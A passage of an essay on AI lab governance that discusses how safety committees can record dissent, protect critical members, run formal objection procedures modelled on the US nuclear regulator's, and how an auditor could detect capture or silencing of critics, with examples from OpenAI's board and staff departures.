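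Even a board with several critics can produce minutes that record only the majority's decision. Useful minutes state the exact question, the evidence members saw, the votes, the minority's reasons, management's reply and a deadline for any promised action. An entry for an invented release might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the company release Model R to paying customers on 14 March with its current cyber safeguards? |
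| Evidence | Members received the 40-page test report on 3 March. They did not see the raw logs. |
| Vote | Four in favour, one against. |
| Majority's reasons | The safeguards stopped 194 of 200 attacks, and staff can suspend an abusive account within an hour. |
| Minority's reasons | All six successful attacks used the same method, which testers tried only 12 times. I would support the release if the safeguards stopped at least 190 of 200 further attacks using it. |
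| Management's reply | We will run these attacks after the release, because a delay would leave customers on an older model with weaker safeguards. |
| Deadline | Management will send the results by 28 March. If more than ten attacks succeed, the committee will meet within two days to decide whether to suspend access. |

The overall failure rate in this example is 3%, but the dissenter noticed that one method worked half the time. Her entry also protects the company from endless objections, because it records what result would change her mind.

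A dissenting board member should write her own reasons for the record, within a word limit, and the secretary should not edit them without her agreement. A summary by the majority could easily turn her precise complaint into a vague "concern about cyber risk". Someone could quote the entry in a lawsuit after an accident, which may worry the company's lawyers, but the entry would also help to show that the company had taken the objection seriously.

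### Publication and the fear of speaking openly

A company doesn't need to publish all this on the day of the release. It could announce the vote count immediately and publish both sides' reasons 90 days later, once engineers have had time to fix the weaknesses those reasons describe. It could redact technical details but send a regulator the full entry. The dissenter should be free to tell readers whether the redactions change the meaning of her argument, as Apollo can under its agreement with OpenAI. On a very small committee, publishing yearly totals would make it harder to identify her.

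Members may speak more cautiously if they know others will read what they said. Some evidence for this comes from the committee that sets America's interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then became less willing to disagree with the chairman in discussion.

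In a 2018 paper, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the same change. They also found that less experienced members conformed more, but that these members prepared more thoroughly. They judged the overall effect to be positive.

This is better evidence about boards than Asch's experiments, because the members were experts making important decisions. But it is mainly evidence against publishing everything people say, since the committee's votes were already public before 1993. A safety board could record votes and considered reasons but leave out who raised which half-formed idea in discussion.

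Recorded votes might also make members too cautious about approving anything, since an inquiry is more likely to blame them for an accident than for a delay. The minutes should therefore include the disadvantages of waiting, as management's reply does in the example.

### Terms, removal and resignation

A critic is safer with a fixed term, as long as she doesn't need anyone's approval to renew it. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can be renewed twice, so a member who wants to stay for nine years has to be approved again two times. A single nonrenewable term of five or six years would avoid this. Staggered terms would also prevent a company from replacing everyone at once.

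Schuett and colleagues would protect members from removal over their decisions. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. A company could still invent a breach, so it should give the member written grounds, with dates and evidence, and time to reply before anyone votes.

A board member's removal should be decided without the person she has criticised, but this rule protects her less than it appears to. Suppose a board of seven includes the chief executive, and another member accuses him of misleading the board. If a simple majority can remove her, he needs four votes, which means his own and those of three colleagues.

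If neither of them may vote, he still has to persuade three of the five remaining members to get a majority. Requiring two-thirds of those members would raise this to four. The two-thirds requirement does more to protect her seat than excluding him does, but excluding him is still worthwhile because it stops him from chairing the discussion or watching his colleagues vote.

A critic may leave anyway, and other people can learn from her reasons. In the United States, a listed company must disclose on *Form 8-K*, which is used to report important events, when a director resigns or refuses to stand again because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. It must also disclose when it removes a director for cause.

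The company must briefly describe the circumstances and file any letter the director wrote about them. It must also give her a copy of its description and a chance to reply, and file any reply within two business days of receiving it.

The rule does not cover the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors, or the directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Under SEC guidance (2008), a company can also avoid filing the form by not renominating a dissenting director, unless that director responds by resigning or refusing to stand for re-election.

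The SEC (2008) takes a broader view of what counts as a disagreement. Citing a case about Hewlett-Packard, it advised that the rule covers a dispute over how a board handled a director's alleged leak and over the board's decision to ask that director to resign.

Companies rarely disclose that a director resigned over a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov's *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* examined 3,825 resignations from the boards of large American companies between 2016 and 2024. The companies attributed only four to a disagreement. Many directors retire or take other jobs, so most of the rest may have had nothing to disclose, but four is still suspiciously low.

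Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022 without any disclosed disagreement, though news reports later described his objections to the company's focus on virtual worlds. Eckstein and Granov think directors keep quiet because they fear being sued, getting a reputation as troublemakers or hurting their friends on the board. Several directors protested publicly only after the dispute was already known.

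A safety board could improve on this rule by letting a departing member publish her own statement. The company might have five working days to ask her to remove trade secrets, but no right to change the reasons she gives. This would work for advisers and trustees as well as directors, and for members whose terms the company chose not to renew.

A good argument against protecting members too well is that someone who can't lose her seat may stop preparing, pursue a private cause or block useful products for years. A fixed term limits how long this can last, and a company can list neglect as a cause for removal, for example if a member misses half the meetings in a year. Publishing members' reasons exposes weak reasoning to criticism.

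A protected critic also has only one vote, so the problem is more serious when a whole body has a veto and chooses its own members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central organisation could oversee the ethics boards of several companies, though someone would also have to choose that organisation's members.

### Money, lawyers and access

Members with secure seats still need the means to check what managers tell them. Meta's Oversight Board has had a budget of $20 million a year, while DeepMind gave its reviewers £50,000. Axon paid each board member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, or $15,000 in a year with the usual two meetings. These bodies did very different work, so the figures don't show what a frontier lab should spend. But a company should commit the money several years in advance, as Meta did.

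Some of this money should pay for the body's own lawyer. The company's lawyers have to protect the company, so their advice may be wrong for a member who wants to know whether she can show a test result to a regulator. The body should choose its lawyer before any dispute begins, because a member who receives a warning may have only a few days to reply.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that some members could attend research teams' meetings to get to know employees and hear about problems earlier. They think internal auditors and outside reviewers are likely to provide the most objective information. Members should also be able to speak to any employee alone, without asking a manager to arrange it, and to request original documents. If the company refuses a request, the minutes should include the refusal and the reason for it.

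Wider access makes leaks more likely. The company can reasonably keep a log of who opened which files and punish anyone who reveals secrets. It should not use the log to find out which employees have been talking to the board.

### A formal procedure with an appeal

Employees who don't sit on any board need a way to put an objection before one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses America's nuclear reactors, has had such a procedure for decades. It lets staff and contractors file a "differing professional opinion" against an established agency position. They can use a separate process to object to a draft before the agency adopts it.

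The NRC (2023) sets out the current procedure in a directive. It works roughly as follows:

1. The employee normally discusses the issue with her managers first. If that fails, she files a form explaining the position she disputes, her own view, the consequences of ignoring it and possible alternatives. She can also nominate reviewers.
2. The agency aims to screen the form within 10 business days and then appoint a panel, usually of three people. One of them comes from her list if she has provided one. The chair can't be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss.
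3. The panel writes a statement of the issues and asks her to agree to it. It may not consider her motives or qualifications.
4. The panel investigates and aims to send its report within 75 business days of its appointment. A senior official then decides, without being bound by the report, and must explain the decision to her.
5. She can appeal to the agency's most senior manager, or to the commissioners themselves if the office concerned reports to them.

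An employee who submits an opinion can ask the agency to publish the file when the case closes, and managers decide what to release. Her managers must give her working time to prepare her case, and a contractor can ask for extra money if the contract doesn't cover the cost. An employee who wants confidentiality can submit her opinion through a manager, but the procedure does not cover fully anonymous opinions.

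She can object, but she has to carry out the final decision even if she still disagrees. DeepMind's campaigners also want the right to refuse work.

Having the objector agree to the statement of issues is especially useful, because the panel then can't answer a weaker objection than the one she made. An employee who files a safety concern at OpenAI has no comparable say in who reviews it and no right of appeal.

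The NRC has reviewed the procedure repeatedly. Its Office of the Inspector General examined the programme in *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, and the NRC put a union representative on another review panel in 2001. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outsiders. The agency's records confirmed complaints about delays but contained no data to test the other concerns.

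Harrison also compared the NRC with NASA, the drug company Pfizer and two other federal agencies. He recommended an ombudsman, an official who helps settle disputes informally, and more openness about the outcome of each case. Staff survey results at the Food and Drug Administration had improved after it made differing opinions more visible.

Senior officials told him that the NRC would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a decent reason to keep them, but an agency satisfied with holding hearings might not notice if it stopped learning from them.

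The procedure has not removed the fear of retaliation. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) gives figures from the agency's own study. In a 2015 survey, only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of someone getting a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view.

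Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticised the NRC, but surveys of the whole workforce typically had response rates of nearly 80%. A separate survey of people who had filed opinions is much weaker evidence. Everyone who answered it in 2016 reported negative consequences, but judging by the percentages, this may have been one person. The study also found there might have been five reports of reprisal in three years.

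According to the NRC, Congress later required the agency to report on how it was carrying out the recommendations that followed the study. No comparable outside body checks whether the AI labs act on what employees tell them in surveys.

Slow decisions would be a bigger problem for an AI company than for a nuclear regulator. The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, a total of more than 42 working weeks. A lab might release a model and replace it in that time. The directive tells senior officials to act on opinions that appear to involve an immediate danger, but it sets no separate deadline for such opinions.

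When an employee objects to a release, a lab could appoint a panel within a day and require a decision within five days, with the release on hold until then. To stop one employee from delaying every launch, the panel could reject a clearly weak objection on the first day and give its reasons in writing. A serious objection could still be rejected on the fifth day, but the people who approved the release would have read it.

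## How capture and silencing can be detected

If a safety committee approves 20 releases in a row without a dissenting vote, the company may have sent it only safe models, the members may have been captured, or managers may have silenced those who objected. The minutes could be identical in each case. Silencing also leaves few traces, because employees who are afraid to object probably won't put that fear in writing.

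An investigator can still measure several things that tend to change when a body loses its critics. The table defines each measure, lists the records it requires and gives an easy way a company could game it.

| Sign | How to calculate it | Records needed | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-opted share | Members appointed under the current chief executive, divided by all members | Appointment dates | Keep loyal members who joined earlier |
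| Dissenting votes | Votes against and abstentions, divided by all votes cast | Minutes and members' own notes | Arrange a few harmless dissents |
| Advice rejected without reasons | Rejections with no written reason, divided by all rejections | Recommendations and replies | Give the same stock reason every time |
| Decisions announced before consultation | Decisions announced before the body saw them, divided by all decisions in its remit | Dated plans, briefings and announcements | Brief members an hour before the announcement |
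| Time from objection to departure | Days from a recorded objection to the person's exit | Objections and personnel files | Wait a year, or make the job unpleasant |
| Restrictions on publication | Papers blocked or delayed, divided by papers submitted | Contracts and review logs | Discourage people from submitting drafts |
| Dissolved teams | Safety teams closed, compared with other teams closed | Staff lists and records of transfers | Keep the team's name and move its people |
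| Fear of retaliation | Share of staff who say they could object without fear | Anonymous surveys and response rates | Run the survey after the critics have left |

Outsiders can usually calculate only the co-opted share, because the other measures need internal records. A company has a reason to game a measure if it knows an auditor relies on it, but gaming several at once is harder. For example, if managers settle every objection before the vote, the minutes will show no dissent, but successive drafts of the release plan should show what the managers changed.

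### Directors who joined under the chief executive

The best-known evidence on co-opted directors comes from *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014). The paper studied companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from 1996 to 2010. It counted directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. Across 18,196 annual observations, an average of 47% of a board's directors were co-opted.

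The study also examined whether boards dismissed chief executives after poor share returns. Companies often present dismissals as voluntary, so the study treated any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. When the share of co-opted directors was one standard deviation higher, or about three more seats on a board of ten, the link between poor returns and dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker. Boards with more co-opted directors also paid their chief executives more and invested more in physical assets.

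The usual test of independence, that a director has no ties to the company, predicted very little. On average, 69% of directors met it. Coles and colleagues found that independent directors who joined after the chief executive took office were associated with weaker monitoring, and those who joined earlier with stronger monitoring.

Successful chief executives stay in the job longer, so more board seats change hands during their tenure, which could by itself produce some of this pattern. The results were similar after the study controlled for tenure. The study also used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that led some companies to appoint new independent directors. Most of the findings held, although the effect on investment was weaker.

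The same calculation gives a high figure for the OpenAI Foundation. Altman became chief executive in 2019. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors. The foundation then added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, in July 2026, and Paul Christiano in September.

| Joined the board | Directors | Co-opted? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adam D'Angelo | No |
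| November 2023 | Bret Taylor | Yes |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman | Yes |
| June to August 2024 | Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter | Yes |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | Yes |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | Yes |
| Founding director, returned in March 2024 | Sam Altman | He is the chief executive |

Nine of the eleven directors, or 82%, joined under Altman. Counting Altman himself, because he left the board and came back, raises the share to 91%. Counting from his return as chief executive in November 2023, and treating Taylor, who joined in the same deal, as already on the board, lowers it to 73%, which is still far above the American average.

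These figures count the seats Altman had a chance to influence, whether or not he filled them with allies, so they don't show that the board is captured. Helen Toner joined in 2021, two years after he became chief executive, so she would have counted as co-opted when she voted to dismiss him. Christiano counts as co-opted too, despite his public doubts about the industry's safety. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Vélez and Vince joined as OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing, and a listing is an ordinary reason to want bankers on a board.

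It is also uncertain how far the American findings apply to a safety board. Coles and colleagues tested whether directors act when a company is doing badly, but a safety board may have to stop a release when the company is doing very well. They did not test whether co-opted boards approve more dangerous products.

Co-opted directors may help some companies. *Co-opted Boards* mentions preliminary evidence that co-option is associated with higher market value at companies that depend heavily on research and specialised skills. *The bright side of co-opted boards* found that it is also associated with more innovation, and that co-opted directors who are independent account for most of the effect. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review, describes a literature divided between these benefits and the harm to monitoring. Most companies would welcome more innovation, but a frontier lab's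 safety board exists partly to slow it down.

### What unanimous votes can show

Suppose a committee has eight members who vote on 20 decisions, and each member has an independent 5% chance of dissenting on each vote. The members cast 160 votes, so we would expect eight dissents on average. The chance of no dissents is 0.95^160, which is about 0.03%, or one in 3,700. If these assumptions were right, an auditor who found a unanimous record would have good reason to think something had suppressed dissent.

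But the members read the same papers and may have similar backgrounds, so they might object to the same releases. If the members always vote together and have a 5% chance of objecting to each decision, the expected number of dissents is still eight. The chance of no dissents rises to 0.95^20, or 36%.

Managers may also bargain with members before the vote. If they settle nine out of ten objections by changing the plan, each member's chance of dissenting falls to 0.5%, and the chance of a unanimous record is about 45%. The lack of dissent would then be a sign of the committee's influence. Minutes that record only decisions make unanimity even weaker evidence of capture or silencing.

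To judge whether a unanimous record suggests capture, an auditor has to estimate how often a healthy committee would be unanimous. Suppose she initially puts the chance that the committee is captured at 20%, and thinks a captured committee would have a 95% chance of never dissenting. If a healthy committee would have a 45% chance of never dissenting, the unanimous record should raise her estimate of capture to only about 35%. If a healthy committee would have a 0.03% chance, she should be almost certain of capture. Her conclusion from the same vote count therefore depends on what she knows about how the committee works.

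### How often real directors dissent

Company directors seem to dissent much less often than the example assumes. Since 2004, China has required listed companies to disclose how their independent directors vote. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) used these records and found 859 proposals, at 609 meetings between 2004 and 2012, on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained.

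Jiang and colleagues found that only 5.9% of independent directors in China ever dissented, and that dissent occurred at about 0.6% of meetings. They cite research from Israel in which directors disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% of meetings. At the Chinese rate, a board would have an 89% chance of holding 20 meetings without dissent.

The study compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals could not explain why some objected and others didn't. Directors in China can serve two three-year terms, and those in their first term were less likely to dissent, presumably because they wanted a second. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders also dissented less. Lawyers were the most likely to object, and the heads of other companies were the least likely.

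Dissenters were less likely to keep their seats at the company where they objected. Companies reappointed 44.6% of them, compared with 55.6% of their colleagues, and 10.7% left before their terms ended, compared with 7.1% of colleagues. Dissenters gained slightly more board seats elsewhere over the next three years. But *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese directors, found that vigilant directors tended to lose directorships and got no long-term reward.

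Companies passed 92% of the disputed proposals anyway. Disclosing the objections still lowered share prices by around 2% to 2.6%, reduced bank lending to the companies and almost always led the regulator to investigate. A safety committee that keeps its votes secret gives up this outside pressure.

Directors in their second term dissented more than colleagues voting on the same proposal, but this pattern disappeared when boards at different companies were compared. The study's explanation is that managers are less likely to put bad proposals to directors who are ready to confront them. An auditor could therefore find that a strict safety committee has a unanimous record because managers never send it their worst plans.

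An increase in dissent can also wrongly suggest that management's proposals have become worse. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* reports that Chinese directors voted against management more often after a regulator punished someone in their network for negligence, possibly because they had become more careful.

Jiang and colleagues caution that some of their findings may not apply outside China, where the state is often a company's largest shareholder. The 0.6% rate is also a poor benchmark for an AI company because a safety committee votes on a small number of risky decisions, while a company board approves many routine ones too. Their method is easier to apply to AI companies than their numbers. If a lab recorded individual votes, an auditor could check whether members dissented less as their renewal approached.

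### Departures and dissolved teams at OpenAI

Staff departures can provide evidence when votes are secret. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that roughly 30 OpenAI employees had worked on the long-term risks of AI and that nearly half had left in a matter of months, leaving about 16. Those who left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

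Kokotajlo described the departures from OpenAI as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. He also described a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. To test this claim, an auditor would need a list of the papers researchers had submitted for approval, with the dates of and reasons for any delays or refusals.

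Kokotajlo had left OpenAI as a critic, his numbers were approximate, and he said he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and considered rigorous debate crucial. That statement doesn't explain why so many of these people left.

To tell whether 14 departures from a group of 30 safety researchers is unusual, we need the rate at which OpenAI's other researchers of similar seniority left in the same months, which is missing. If that rate was 15%, we would expect four or five departures, and 14 would be striking. If it was 40%, we would expect 12, and 14 would look fairly ordinary.

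The time from objection to departure is even harder to calculate. Kokotajlo told Fortune that his concerns began before November 2023, and he left at least five months later, but it is unclear which date to count from because he may have had concerns before he voiced them. An auditor would need to know when each person first raised an objection with a manager, and how long comparable colleagues who had not objected stayed at the company.

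According to Kokotajlo, after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, some of those who stayed at the company could do similar work on other teams, so closing the team did not end all of its research. In 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, created in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

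OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in January 2026, according to the organisation chart *OpenAI* (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2026). A company of that size could easily reorganise seven people for reasons unrelated to dissent. The right comparison is between the share of its safety teams that it closed and the share of its other teams. If it closed two of its ten safety teams and 20 of 100 other teams, both rates would be 20%, and the safety closures would be weak evidence of silencing.

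An auditor should also check who now does the work that a safety team used to do. If the Superalignment researchers could once tell senior leaders that a model was unsafe, the auditor should find out who can do so now. An auditor who looks only for closed teams would miss a company that keeps a team's name but moves its experienced people elsewhere.

Senior safety resignations also need to be compared with departures from other parts of the company. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave in July. That autumn, India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* listed several other senior leaders who had left or become advisers, including Fidji Simo and Brad Lightcap, neither of whom worked in safety. With so many executives leaving, one safety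 departure is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats critics.

### A check that an auditor could run in a year

An outside auditor could investigate most of these signs in a year if a company gave her full access, which the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 do not guarantee. She could spend the first three months collecting documents:

- appointment and departure dates for the past five years, with the names of candidates the company considered and rejected
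- final minutes, earlier drafts and members' own notes
- every recommendation and the company's reply
- plans, messages and announcements for ten decisions that she selects herself
- employment contracts, exit agreements and the log of papers submitted for approval
- staff lists, records of transfers and the reasons for dismissals
- staff survey questions, response rates and results by team.

She could then spend five months interviewing about 40 people. They should include all current members, former members, the person who writes the minutes, employees from closed teams and candidates the company rejected. She should choose some employees at random, so that managers can't assume that everyone who meets her has a complaint. The company should release all of them from their confidentiality agreements for these interviews and let them meet her away from the office.

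She can also use the documents and interviews to estimate how many objections she has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose the documents reveal 12 objections, the interviews reveal 10, and 6 appear in both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. She has found 16 different objections, so about 4 are probably missing.

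This estimate is probably too low. The method assumes that an objection missing from the documents is as likely as any other to come up in an interview, but someone who was afraid to write it down may also be afraid to tell an auditor.

In the remaining months, she would compare the records and decide whether the company needs a wider inquiry. Any of these findings would be a good reason for one:

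- Managers left a written objection out of the papers for a release decision.
- The company announced two or more decisions in the body's remit before consulting it.
- People who objected left at more than twice the rate of similar colleagues, and the company has no dated reasons for their departures.
- A contract forbids current or former staff to criticise the company.
- Safety staff are at least 15 percentage points less likely than other staff to say they could object without fear.
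- Managers tried to find out who had spoken to the auditor.

Nobody has tested these thresholds, and percentages based on a few people can mislead. If two of four objectors left, the departure rate is 50%, but this could easily be chance. The auditor would learn more by reading the personnel files of the two who left than by calculating a percentage.

A company could prepare for the audit by coaching witnesses, moving sensitive conversations to the phone or behaving well for a year. The auditor can make this harder by examining decisions the company made before it hired her and by not revealing in advance which ones she will choose. She should also ask former employees how the company usually communicates, since an executive who suddenly stops writing emails may be trying to avoid leaving a record.

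Even honest interviews may not reveal capture. To look for it, the auditor could give the original papers for five past releases to five outside specialists and ask how they would have voted. She should not tell them what the committee decided or what happened after the release. If four of them would have delayed a release that the committee approved unanimously, she should ask its members to explain the difference. They may have known something not in the papers, or they may have stopped asking the questions the outsiders asked.
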